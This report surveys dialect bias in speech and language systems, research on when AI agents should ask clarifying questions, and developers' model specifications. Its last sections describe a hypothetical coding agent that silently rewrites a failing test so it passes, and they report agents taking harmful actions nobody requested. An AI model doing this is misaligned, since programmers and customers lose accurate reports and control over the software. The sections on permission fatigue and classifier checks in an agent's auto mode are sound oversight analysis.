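Some newer speech recognisers write the transcript using a language model trained on ordinary text, which might replace unfamiliar speech with standard phrases. Ginjala and colleagues also tested for this problem. On clean recordings, the gaps in accuracy between ethnic groups were no wider for these systems than for Whisper, which learns likely wording from transcripts.

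Whisper had a serious problem with Indian accents. Its large-v3 version transcribed a suggestion to "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". On Indian-accented speech, large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0%, compared with 17.6% for a much smaller version of Whisper, and about half of its errors were words it had added.

### Three failures that need different remedies

A system can fail a dialect speaker by misunderstanding the request, converting their words to standard English without being asked, or understanding them but giving a worse answer than it would give someone else.

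In July 2025, a radio presenter in Derby phoned the city council's AI assistant on air. The German broadcaster DW reported that the assistant struggled with words such as "mardy", which means complaining, and "duck", a local way of saying "dear".

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 informal messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies. The raters scored replies to the eight less prestigious varieties, such as Jamaican and Nigerian English, 9% worse for comprehension of the message than replies to standard American and British English. They also rated these replies 15% more condescending, 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning.

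The gap in comprehension was the smallest of the four, which suggests that better comprehension alone wouldn't be enough. But the standard American and British messages came from Reddit, while many of the others came from personal letters, and different people rated each variety. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the messages or the raters rather than the dialect. The models are also several generations old.

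Later work on German had similar findings. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) compared sentences in seven regional dialects with standard German versions. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and the bias also affected decisions about them. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than giving it text in the dialect. A profile setting that tells an assistant which dialect its user speaks could therefore increase bias against the user, even if it helps the assistant understand them.

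Replying in standard English to a message in another dialect is different from converting the user's text without being asked. GPT-3.5's replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of standard American messages but only 16% of those in Indian English and 2% of those in Jamaican English. These replies were the model's own words, and people often answer each other in different varieties. A model would be converting the user's text if it were asked to shorten a letter written in Jamaican English and returned it in American English.

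Dictation is a clearer example because the transcript becomes the user's message. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, joined clips in two languages to make 400 recordings and played them to 11 dictation systems. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and the researchers' own installation of Whisper lost the other language in 86–99% of the recordings. Two systems from OpenAI and one from Meta lost it in at most 20%.

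Someone who selects English may want the system to ignore every other language, or may only be naming the language they use most. Selecting both languages reduced the losses in the three worst systems to 33–46%, but users first have to notice that part of their message is missing. The recordings switched between languages rather than dialects, but a system that strictly follows its language setting could cause similar problems for people who mix languages and dialects.

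Language models that fix grammar also tend to change text that was already acceptable. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reduces this by having a model correct a sentence several times and keeping only the changes that most versions share. This should remove stray edits, but it probably won't protect a dialect form that the model treats as a mistake every time, because most versions will share that change.

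### Should systems convert dialect to standard English?

Conversion can help a system do what the user wants. If someone asks an image generator for "a mardy toddler" and the generator doesn't know "mardy", changing it to "sulky" may produce the right picture. The Taobao shopper who searched for a "self-building" toy had a similar problem.

A dialect has its own grammar, and an assistant that converts it as if it were faulty standard English can change the meaning of an instruction. In African American English, "she be working" means that she usually works, whether or not she is working now. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Don't call my sister in the mornings, she be working." If the assistant converts this to "she is working", it may decide that the instruction applied only to today.

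Conversion also treats the user's language as an error, even when it preserves the meaning. People who already hear at school or work that they speak badly may reasonably resent the same message from their phone. Hiding the conversion spares them the insult but stops them from catching a mistake. A company that finds a converter good enough has less reason to build a system that understands the dialect.

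These objections are strongest when the converted text replaces the user's own. An assistant could make a standard English copy to help it interpret a request, but use the original in anything it saves or sends. It could also work out what it would do with each version and ask the user only if the actions differed. That would catch the mistake about the sister, provided the assistant understood the original well enough to notice the difference.

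Replying in the user's dialect isn't an obvious improvement either. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imitate the style of each message, raters scored its replies lower for comprehension and higher for stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations scored better than GPT-3.5's for comprehension but 18% worse for stereotyping. One Singaporean rater found a reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy", while a Nigerian rater was glad that ChatGPT was almost "responding like people like me". Since opinions differ, it makes sense to reply in plain standard English unless the user asks for something else.

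### The cost of asking every time

A system could avoid many of these errors by confirming what it heard, but the people it understands least would have to do the most work. If a taxi company's phone line read back every street name with the average accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' test, callers in the English-only group would have to correct its first attempt in 36 of 100 calls, and other callers in 54. If each new attempt had the same chance of success, the two groups would need about 1.6 and 2.2 attempts on average. The real difference could be larger, because a model that mishears a name once may well mishear it again from the same voice.

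Removing the question would send more of those callers to the wrong street, which is worse. It would be better to make the question easier to answer, for example by texting the caller a map to tap. The company could also ask only when the transcript matches no street or several similar ones. That would miss cases where the model confidently picks the wrong street, so the model would still need to tell the caller which street it chose.

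### Reports, dictionaries and leaving names alone

Separate error rates for each group can reveal problems that disappear in an overall average, but the result depends on which groups a company compares. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found that IBM's system had a word error rate of 21% for both African American and white speakers from the Pacific Northwest, but 35% for Mexican American speakers. A report on only the first two groups would have shown no gap.

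Some people don't appear in the figures. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that a system may not support a speaker's language, such as Wolof or Igbo, so there is no transcript in which to count errors. A report should therefore also list the languages and dialects that a company hasn't tested.

Companies can produce such reports without recording every user's ethnicity. They can use recordings from volunteers, as Ginjala and colleagues did, or run pairs of names through their own search engines.

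Personal dictionaries help users more directly. Someone called Cathal can add his name once and stop his own software from changing it. But the University of Portsmouth's *managing autocorrect and spellcheck in microsoft 365* warns that a change in one Microsoft app doesn't always carry over to the others. His dictionary also doesn't stop other people's phones from changing his name when they write to him.

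A shared list can cover more people. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft planned to let a custom dictionary for meeting transcripts hold 1,000 entries per language by the end of January 2026, enough for the names of everyone in a large department. But the speech models that had the complete list of San Francisco streets still got about a quarter of them wrong.

Other documents can help a system choose the right name. *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) reports that Whisper transcribed the name "Alberucci" as "Alba Rutschi". The researchers had GPT-4o correct such errors using official summaries of the same parliamentary sessions. When they tried GPT-4.1 instead, it also kept changing verb forms without being asked. A system that consults a document to check a name should change only the name.

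For typed text, the simplest remedy is to leave names unchanged by default. This also protects people named in other users' messages, though more misspelled names will get through. A keyboard can still underline a doubtful name or suggest another spelling, preferably one from the user's contacts. LinkedIn's experience is a reason to be careful even with suggestions, especially if they consistently replace one group's names with another's.

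Speech recognition needs better training as well, because it can't leave a spoken name as it is. Zhou and colleagues used a speech generator to copy the voices of people speaking other languages and insert American street names into their sentences. They cut out the names and trained Whisper on them. Training on fewer than 1,000 of these recordings improved its transcription of street names by nearly 60%, relative to the original model, for people whose primary language wasn't only English. This reduces both errors and the need for questions. But the trainers have to know the names in advance, so the method suits a taxi company with a street map better than a dictation app that may have to transcribe any name.

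## Experiments with AI agents that can ask before acting

Any question takes the user some effort to answer, but it improves the result only if the answer changes what the agent does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used this idea in REVOIR, an algorithm they published in September 2026. At each turn, REVOIR estimates how well things would go if the agent asked a question and if the agent acted immediately, then picks the better option.

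### How REVOIR decides

Take the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film with Edmund Gwenn or the 1994 remake with Richard Attenborough. REVOIR handles such a request in four steps:

1. A language model proposes and scores several readings of the request, and the algorithm turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve the user under each reading. The weighted average is the value of acting. If the user can correct the agent, REVOIR also simulates a correction for each reading and adds the value of a second attempt.
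3. The model drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates the reply a user would give under each reading, updates the weights, and estimates how good the next answer would then be.
4. The algorithm subtracts the cost of the messages and asks the best question only if that is worth more than acting.

In the question-answering test, the penalty for a message depended on how many words the user was willing to read and write. There was no penalty up to that limit, but it rose with each word beyond it, reaching the value of a perfect answer at twice the limit.

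Some invented numbers show how corrections change the decision. Suppose REVOIR gives the 1947 film a weight of 70% and the remake 30%. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and any reply from the user costs 0.1. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" at once is worth 0.7. Asking which film the user means is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct a wrong answer, acting at once is worth

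0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

and REVOIR answers without asking. Everyone has to reply to a question, but only the 30% who meant the remake have to send a correction.

REVOIR estimates the value of each question separately, whereas Horvitz's thresholds take the value of asking as given. But REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can skip a question that would be useful mainly because of the follow-up it allows.

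### Two tests with simulated users

In both tests, a language model played the user. The first test used ambiguous factual questions. The simulated user knew the correct reading of each question, and another model graded the agent's final answer from 0 to 1.

With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly scored 0.49. REVOIR scored 0.54 after about two questions on its smallest word budget. A standard agent that reasons before each move also scored 0.54, but asked almost four questions. An agent that already had the correct answer and only needed to put it into words scored 0.62, so asking questions could not have raised the score by much.

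In the second test, the agent did household tasks such as making breakfast in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. Each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles it had as examples and 56% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

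The examples account for part of that lead, since REVOIR satisfied only 50–52% without them. It still did about as well as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. REVOIR was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before starting work, while the other agents could ask along the way.

### Corrections in place of questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the first test in two versions, one where the agent's first answer was final and one where the user could reply with a correction. When corrections were available, REVOIR asked about half as many questions (1.0 instead of 1.9 on the smallest budget, and 2.6 instead of 5.6 on the largest), and its answers were slightly better. The total number of questions and corrections also fell on every budget except the smallest. The standard agent asked more questions when corrections were available,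 4.5 instead of 3.8.

This saving depends on users noticing wrong answers. REVOIR assumes they do, because it sets the chance of a correction equal to the chance that the reading it ranks most likely is wrong. If only half of the people who meant the remake notice the mistake, acting at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.84, and asking is better again. Acting first is better in this example only if at least about three in four of them notice.

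A simulated user compares every answer with a written statement of the intended meaning, which few real users do. A small check with people suggests that this difference matters. Nine people read logged conversations, imagined that they were the user, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. In six of the other 17, people accepted an answer that conflicted with the meaning they were supposed to have in mind, and the simulated user rejected it.

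### More reasoning, fewer questions

The researchers also ran the standard agent on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models use the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they need more information.

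When allowed to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat all the question-asking methods without asking anything, because it tended to answer several readings at once. For the Santa question, it listed actors from four productions. The grading favoured this approach by not penalising long answers, but the approach is reasonable for factual questions and resembles the mixed form that search engines use. It doesn't work when an agent has to choose one reading, such as whether to send a confidential draft to CNN or CCN.

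### Coding agents with missing details

Programming tests are useful in these experiments because software can check whether the agent's work does what the user wanted. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) took 500 real reports of software problems and had GPT-4o write a vaguer summary of each. It gave coding agents the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full report.

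All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions than when they had only the summary. The largest relative gain was 74%, equivalent to a rise from 20% to about 35%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while two weaker models reached 54% and 59% of theirs. The gains may be smaller in real use, because vague reports written by people contained more error messages and code than the summaries did.

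The agents almost never asked questions unless told to. In a second experiment, they received either a full report or a summary and could choose whether to ask. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. When the instructions called questions critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly about only 3% of the full reports. The same instructions made Llama 3.1 70B ask about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Developers can't assume that one instruction will produce sensible questions from every model.

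Agents can also fail after getting an answer. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) describes coding sessions in which a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions, inspects the work and reveals further requirements along the way. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks as they did with complete instructions. Missing information was seldom the only reason they failed, as they also introduced bugs and forgot requirements the user had already given them.

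### When a question comes too late

An agent that builds a report by calendar quarter when the user meant fiscal quarters may have to redo most of it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a clarification loses its value. The researchers removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally took. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment separated the effect of timing from each model's skill at noticing that information is missing.

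The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. A missing goal means that the instruction didn't specify what to produce, and a missing input means that it didn't specify which data to use.

| What was missing | Full instructions | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in tasks using online tools | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
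| Input, in tasks using online tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, in coding tasks | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, in coding tasks | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as agents that had it from the start, but most of the benefit of learning it was gone by the halfway point. The goal affects nearly every action, while an input affects only the steps that use it, and an agent can sometimes work out an input by exploring its environment.

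Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their coding results contradict this, since even information that arrived 90% of the way through was much better than none, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, which is probably why some early clarifications appear to work better than full instructions. In a third set of tasks, simulating office work, agents failed so often that timing made little visible difference.

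When the researchers let agents ask questions on their own initiative in 300 office sessions, the questions came late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its questions came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are about a year old.

Asking at the start also has a drawback, because the agent doesn't yet know what it could find out alone. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't learn from it. When the goal is missing, the tool tasks leave little time to explore, so an agent should look around briefly and settle the goal before it starts building.

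In some tasks, nearly all the useful questions come before the agent starts. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to question users before a research run that might take half an hour. The training gave a message full marks for format if it asked one question, half marks if it asked two, and none if it asked more. It also penalised repeated and irrelevant questions. The resulting reports suited simulated users better than reports that followed the questions built into commercial research tools.

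The best time to ask also depends on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent searches for the missing detail itself, the person stays free to help with the other tasks. If the agent can do other work while it waits for a reply, it has more reason to ask immediately.

### Better questions, and fewer of them

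The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of their quality. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but Qwen obtained only about 5% more information by the researchers' measure. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that an ordinary user wouldn't know.

More recent models can also ask unnecessary questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

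One way to improve questions is to reward a model for what it learns from them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch a customer-service agent and decide, after each of its actions, whether to ask the user something. They scored each question by how much the reply raised the model's probability for the user's true goal:

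reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)

The score also divides each term by the length of the goal so that long goals don't distort the result. Staying silent scores 0. A question that gets a useless reply scores about 0, or less if the reply is distracting.

Across five different agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking about 1.2 questions per task. This is a modest gain, measured on only 165 tasks. In a test with just one agent, training the model on another language model's judgments of its questions gave worse results than never asking, so questions that read well may not be the ones that help.

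Success was highest when Deng and colleagues allowed a moderate number of questions, and levelled off or fell when they allowed more. They suggest that long exchanges distract the agent. One agent's success rate was 15.4% without questions and 17.8% with the trained model, but even with the user's full instructions it was only 18%, so most of its failures were not caused by misunderstanding the user.

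An agent that uses information gain to decide when to stop asking questions can keep learning about the user after the replies no longer affect what it does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR that valued information for its own sake. With GPT-5.4-mini, this version asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as the ordinary one, and its final answers were about as good.

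*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant to ask questions about short image-generation requests. Each request was made from a detailed description of a photograph, with up to 15 details hidden. The assistant was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered by questioning a simulated user. Training raised that share from 28% to 78% when the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail. Training made almost no difference when it couldn't ask any, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better.

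The researchers then had 76 people try to reproduce photographs over 456 rounds. Participants wrote their own prompts and could stop answering the assistant's questions whenever they liked. The assistant wrote the final prompt without showing it to them, as GPT-4 did in Jahani and colleagues' experiment, but unlike GPT-4, it could use their answers.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
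|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the whole exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Participants answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got closer to the photograph, although they had more to read and write. The gain in similarity is small in absolute terms, and it doesn't show that asking was better than acting, because both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them. No participant received a picture straight away that they could then correct, which is often the preferred alternative in REVOIR.

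### Do simulated users exaggerate the value of asking?

Apart from those 76 people, almost every user in the experiments above was a language model that had been given the user's wishes in writing and usually answered whatever the agent asked. This could distort the results. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time without asking and 90% of the time after a useful reply. If simulated users always reply usefully, asking adds 30 percentage points. If only 60% of real users do, and the rest leave the agent no better informed, asking adds 18. If a question is worth the user's trouble only when it adds more than 20 points, the simulation would favour asking even though the agent should act without asking real users.

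In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shop problems to the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite and cooperative, and they tended to give names and order numbers without being asked.

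The last habit can have the opposite effect, making the test understate the value of asking, because a user who volunteers everything at the start leaves the agent less to learn from a later question. Inflated success rates therefore don't prove that the test also overstates the value of questions. To find out, researchers would need to compare real and simulated users, both when the agent can ask questions and when it can't. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary whether the agent could ask.

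The image study comes closest. The trained assistant's advantage over the untrained one, on various measures of similarity, ranged from 0.040 to 0.195 in simulation and from 0.014 to 0.034 with people. This fits the suspicion that simulations exaggerate, but the prompts also differed. The simulated requests had details deliberately removed, while half of the participants' prompts were at least 74 words long, so questions had less missing detail to recover.

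Impatience alone doesn't explain the difference. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained an assistant on simulated users who might stop answering at any time, but with such users it did no better than the assistant trained on patient ones. REVOIR gave similar results when a fifth of the simulated replies were dismissals such as "I don't remember exactly." Real people can also misunderstand a question or give a confident wrong answer, which is harder to detect than a refusal.

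Simulated users sometimes make asking look less useful than it is. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. When one agent asked which year the user meant, all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024, and every attempt failed. Simulated users can also be too helpful. One that revealed the goal in response to any vague question would have rewarded bad questions, so Deng and colleagues used a stricter one for training.

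Success rates can also hide whether an agent needed to ask. *EgoUseBench* (2026) describes a review of 78 successful runs on tasks with an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two readings of the request were still possible. The agent happened to choose correctly, and a score based on the final result doesn't distinguish a lucky choice from understanding the user.

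The distortion is greater for some users than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A company that uses simulated users to decide how often its agent should ask questions would know least about how those questions work for people whose speech its systems may already misunderstand.

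Participants in these studies had clearer goals than many users do. Zhou and colleagues gave participants written tasks to act out, and those in the image study could see the photograph throughout. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a holiday may not know whether they want a beach or a city until they see a plan. A question or a rough draft they can reject could help them decide, but none of these experiments compared the two.

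## What AI developers tell their models to do, and what the models do

Most coding agents in those experiments asked few questions unless their instructions encouraged them to ask. Developers also try to train such habits into their models. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing the behaviour they want. OpenAI released a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

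Such documents have to cover cases like this invented one. The specification for an online shop's software requires a discount on orders of $100 or more. An automated test with an order of exactly $100 fails because the code gives the discount only above $100. A programmer tells an agent to get the test to pass. The agent notices that the shop's website advertises the discount on orders "over $100" and concludes that the specification is wrong.

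| | What the agent does | What it tells the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal request | Changes the code to match the specification | The test passes |
| Silent reinterpretation | Changes the test to expect no discount | The test passes |
| Disclosed reinterpretation | Changes the test to expect no discount | The test passes because the agent changed it, and here is how to restore it |
| Suggested reinterpretation | Changes the code to match the specification | The test passes, but the website disagrees with the specification |

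If an agent reports only that a test passed, the programmer cannot tell whether it followed the instruction or silently reinterpreted it. Customers who spend exactly $100 get the discount in one case but not in the other.

### OpenAI's rules on guessing and asking

OpenAI wants its models to do more than follow the literal request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they will face situations their instructions don't address and will need to understand what people intend. The 2026 version of the Model Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values.

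OpenAI's Model Spec also limits how far a model may act on its guess about what a user wants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might decide as a decision they have already made.

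In the discount example, the agent's conclusion about the specification is that kind of prediction, so the agent should change the code as asked and mention the website. This is suggested reinterpretation. Milli and colleagues also recommended erring on the side of obedience, but the robots in their model couldn't raise a doubt while obeying.

The previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025) was less clear on this point. It included instructions "suspected to be mistaken" among those that don't apply to a request, which it said models should typically ignore. It also referred models to a separate rule about respecting both the letter and the spirit of instructions. Without that rule, an agent could have dropped the $100 requirement only because it suspected an error.

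Under the 2026 version, models should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if possible, according to Mowshowitz. They should check with the user when they expect the user might not endorse the request on reflection, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. The shop's code can't cover both readings of a discount rule, because each order either gets the discount or doesn't, so the agent has to choose a reading or ask.

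OpenAI has separate rules for going beyond a request. Its *Model Release Notes* describe two, added in September 2025 as its models began to act as agents. One compares the model to a consultant with a client and allows it to take only the actions and incur only the costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The other tells the model to prefer reversible approaches and to minimise and disclose irreversible actions.

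Implicit agreement leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The programmer has obviously agreed to a change in the code, but an overconfident agent could argue that anyone who wants a test to pass also wants it to be correct, and treat that as permission to rewrite the test.

### Who can turn off disclosure

In October 2026, OpenAI changed its rule on side effects from a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers can override, to a user-level one, which is easier to override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although when he consulted Claude Opus, its assessment was that the change made no practical difference because of what users could already do.

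This flexibility makes sense for an experienced programmer who is tired of notices. But under the 2025 definitions, companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also override user-level rules, and their customers may never see the companies' instructions. If those definitions still hold, a company could turn off notices about side effects without its customers knowing. Google's users, by contrast, can see a correction notice even if they choose to ignore it.

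Models may also use what they remember about a user without mentioning it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection of the Model Spec covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as saying that models should use this information silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request.

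Suppose someone has told ChatGPT that they are vegetarian and later asks for a dinner recipe. They will usually be glad to get a meatless one without any comment. If they are cooking for a guest who eats meat, the lack of comment matters more, because the model hasn't told them that it ruled out recipes with meat.

### Rules or judgment?

Google's promise about spelling covers a narrow, easily recognised kind of change. An agent may make hundreds of small interpretations in one task, such as what to name a variable, and reporting them all would make the notice about the discount easy to miss. Someone therefore has to decide which departures are worth reporting, and OpenAI and Anthropic leave much of that decision to the model.

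Anthropic argues that a model which understands the reasons for a principle can apply it in new situations, while a fixed rule can work badly in cases nobody anticipated. It therefore explains its reasons at length in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses in training and which describes its content as directly shaping Claude's behaviour. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. That training doesn't settle the discount case, because the request is clear and the doubt is about the specification. Claude has to recognise that the programmer would want to know about the website.

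Anthropic keeps a few absolute rules for especially high-stakes behaviour, and it acknowledges that rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. Those advantages are also good reasons to have a rule about disclosure. Checking whether an agent reported changing a test is much easier than checking whether it used good judgment about what the programmer wanted.

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. It argued in 2025 that a model could work out some answers from general principles, such as whether to explain the code it writes, but that doing so every time would make its behaviour less predictable. OpenAI also opposes letting models choose which instructions to obey because the company would then be judging moral questions for everyone who uses them, and it says it values users' autonomy and intellectual freedom too much to do that.

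The Model Spec is detailed, but Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the considerations are closely balanced. The angry email is fairly easy, since a user loses little by reading one sentence of advice. It is harder to say how sure an agent should be before interrupting someone who has asked not to be disturbed.

OpenAI's models also don't always follow the document. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the October version, quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The 2025 version contained the same admission. In March, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) announced a set of tests that OpenAI now has for measuring the gap.

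### How often Claude stops and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users interrupt Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for programmers. It counts interruptions by turn, the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

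Experienced users also let Claude act without any manual approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic says beginners have less reason to interrupt because they check each action before it happens, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. An override rate can therefore rise because people supervise differently, even if the system makes no more mistakes.

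Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. These were the common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
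| To run tests or look for the cause of a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns (9% × 32%). This figure doesn't measure how often Claude misreads a request, because some of these interruptions correct technical mistakes and users don't notice every misreading.

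The figures for Claude's own stops also don't show whether it stops at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary and that product features may prompt others. The data is from late 2025 and early 2026 and covers a single product used mostly for programming.

### Approval by habit

Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate could mean Claude was asking about the right things.

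An experiment suggests that people often approve dangerous commands out of habit. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

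When people approve commands so easily, their approval is almost no evidence that they agree. Suppose 2% of commands are dangerous, and users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approved command still has about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous.

The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a misreading can look reasonable. If the sixtieth request in a session is for permission to edit the discount test, many programmers will probably click "yes" without considering what the edit does to the shop's prices, and their approval will be on record.

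People ignored Google's "Did you mean" suggestions, but they readily approve coding agents' permission requests. In both cases, they tend to do whatever lets them get on with their work. A searcher can carry on without clicking the suggestion, but a programmer has to answer a permission request before the agent continues, and "yes" is the quickest answer. The same good guess can therefore be accepted less often as a search suggestion than as a permission request.

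People paid more attention to Claude's plans than to its individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of requests. A plan describes the whole approach, so a programmer can compare it with what they had in mind, and only has to do so once. Some rejected plans may have matched the request, since people also change their minds when they see a plan. People who ask for plans may also have harder tasks. Even so, a plan seems a much better place to mention a conflict between the website and the specification than one of many permission requests. OpenAI added a similar feature to ChatGPT in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Thinking began outlining its approach at the start so that users could redirect it while it worked.

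### When software does the checking

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking for most of these approvals by default on several of its plans. In the new "auto mode", a classifier model checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to manual approval.

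The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These rates are weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

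These results support using automatic checks to prevent damage, but most misreadings do no damage of that kind. On Anthropic's scale of harm, a fully reversible change on the user's own computer scores 0 out of 10, so rewriting the discount test would score 0 until somebody released the software. The classifier also assesses whether an action fits the user's intent and might catch the change. But there is no strong reason for it to block an ordinary file edit, so the programmer still depends on the agent to report the change.

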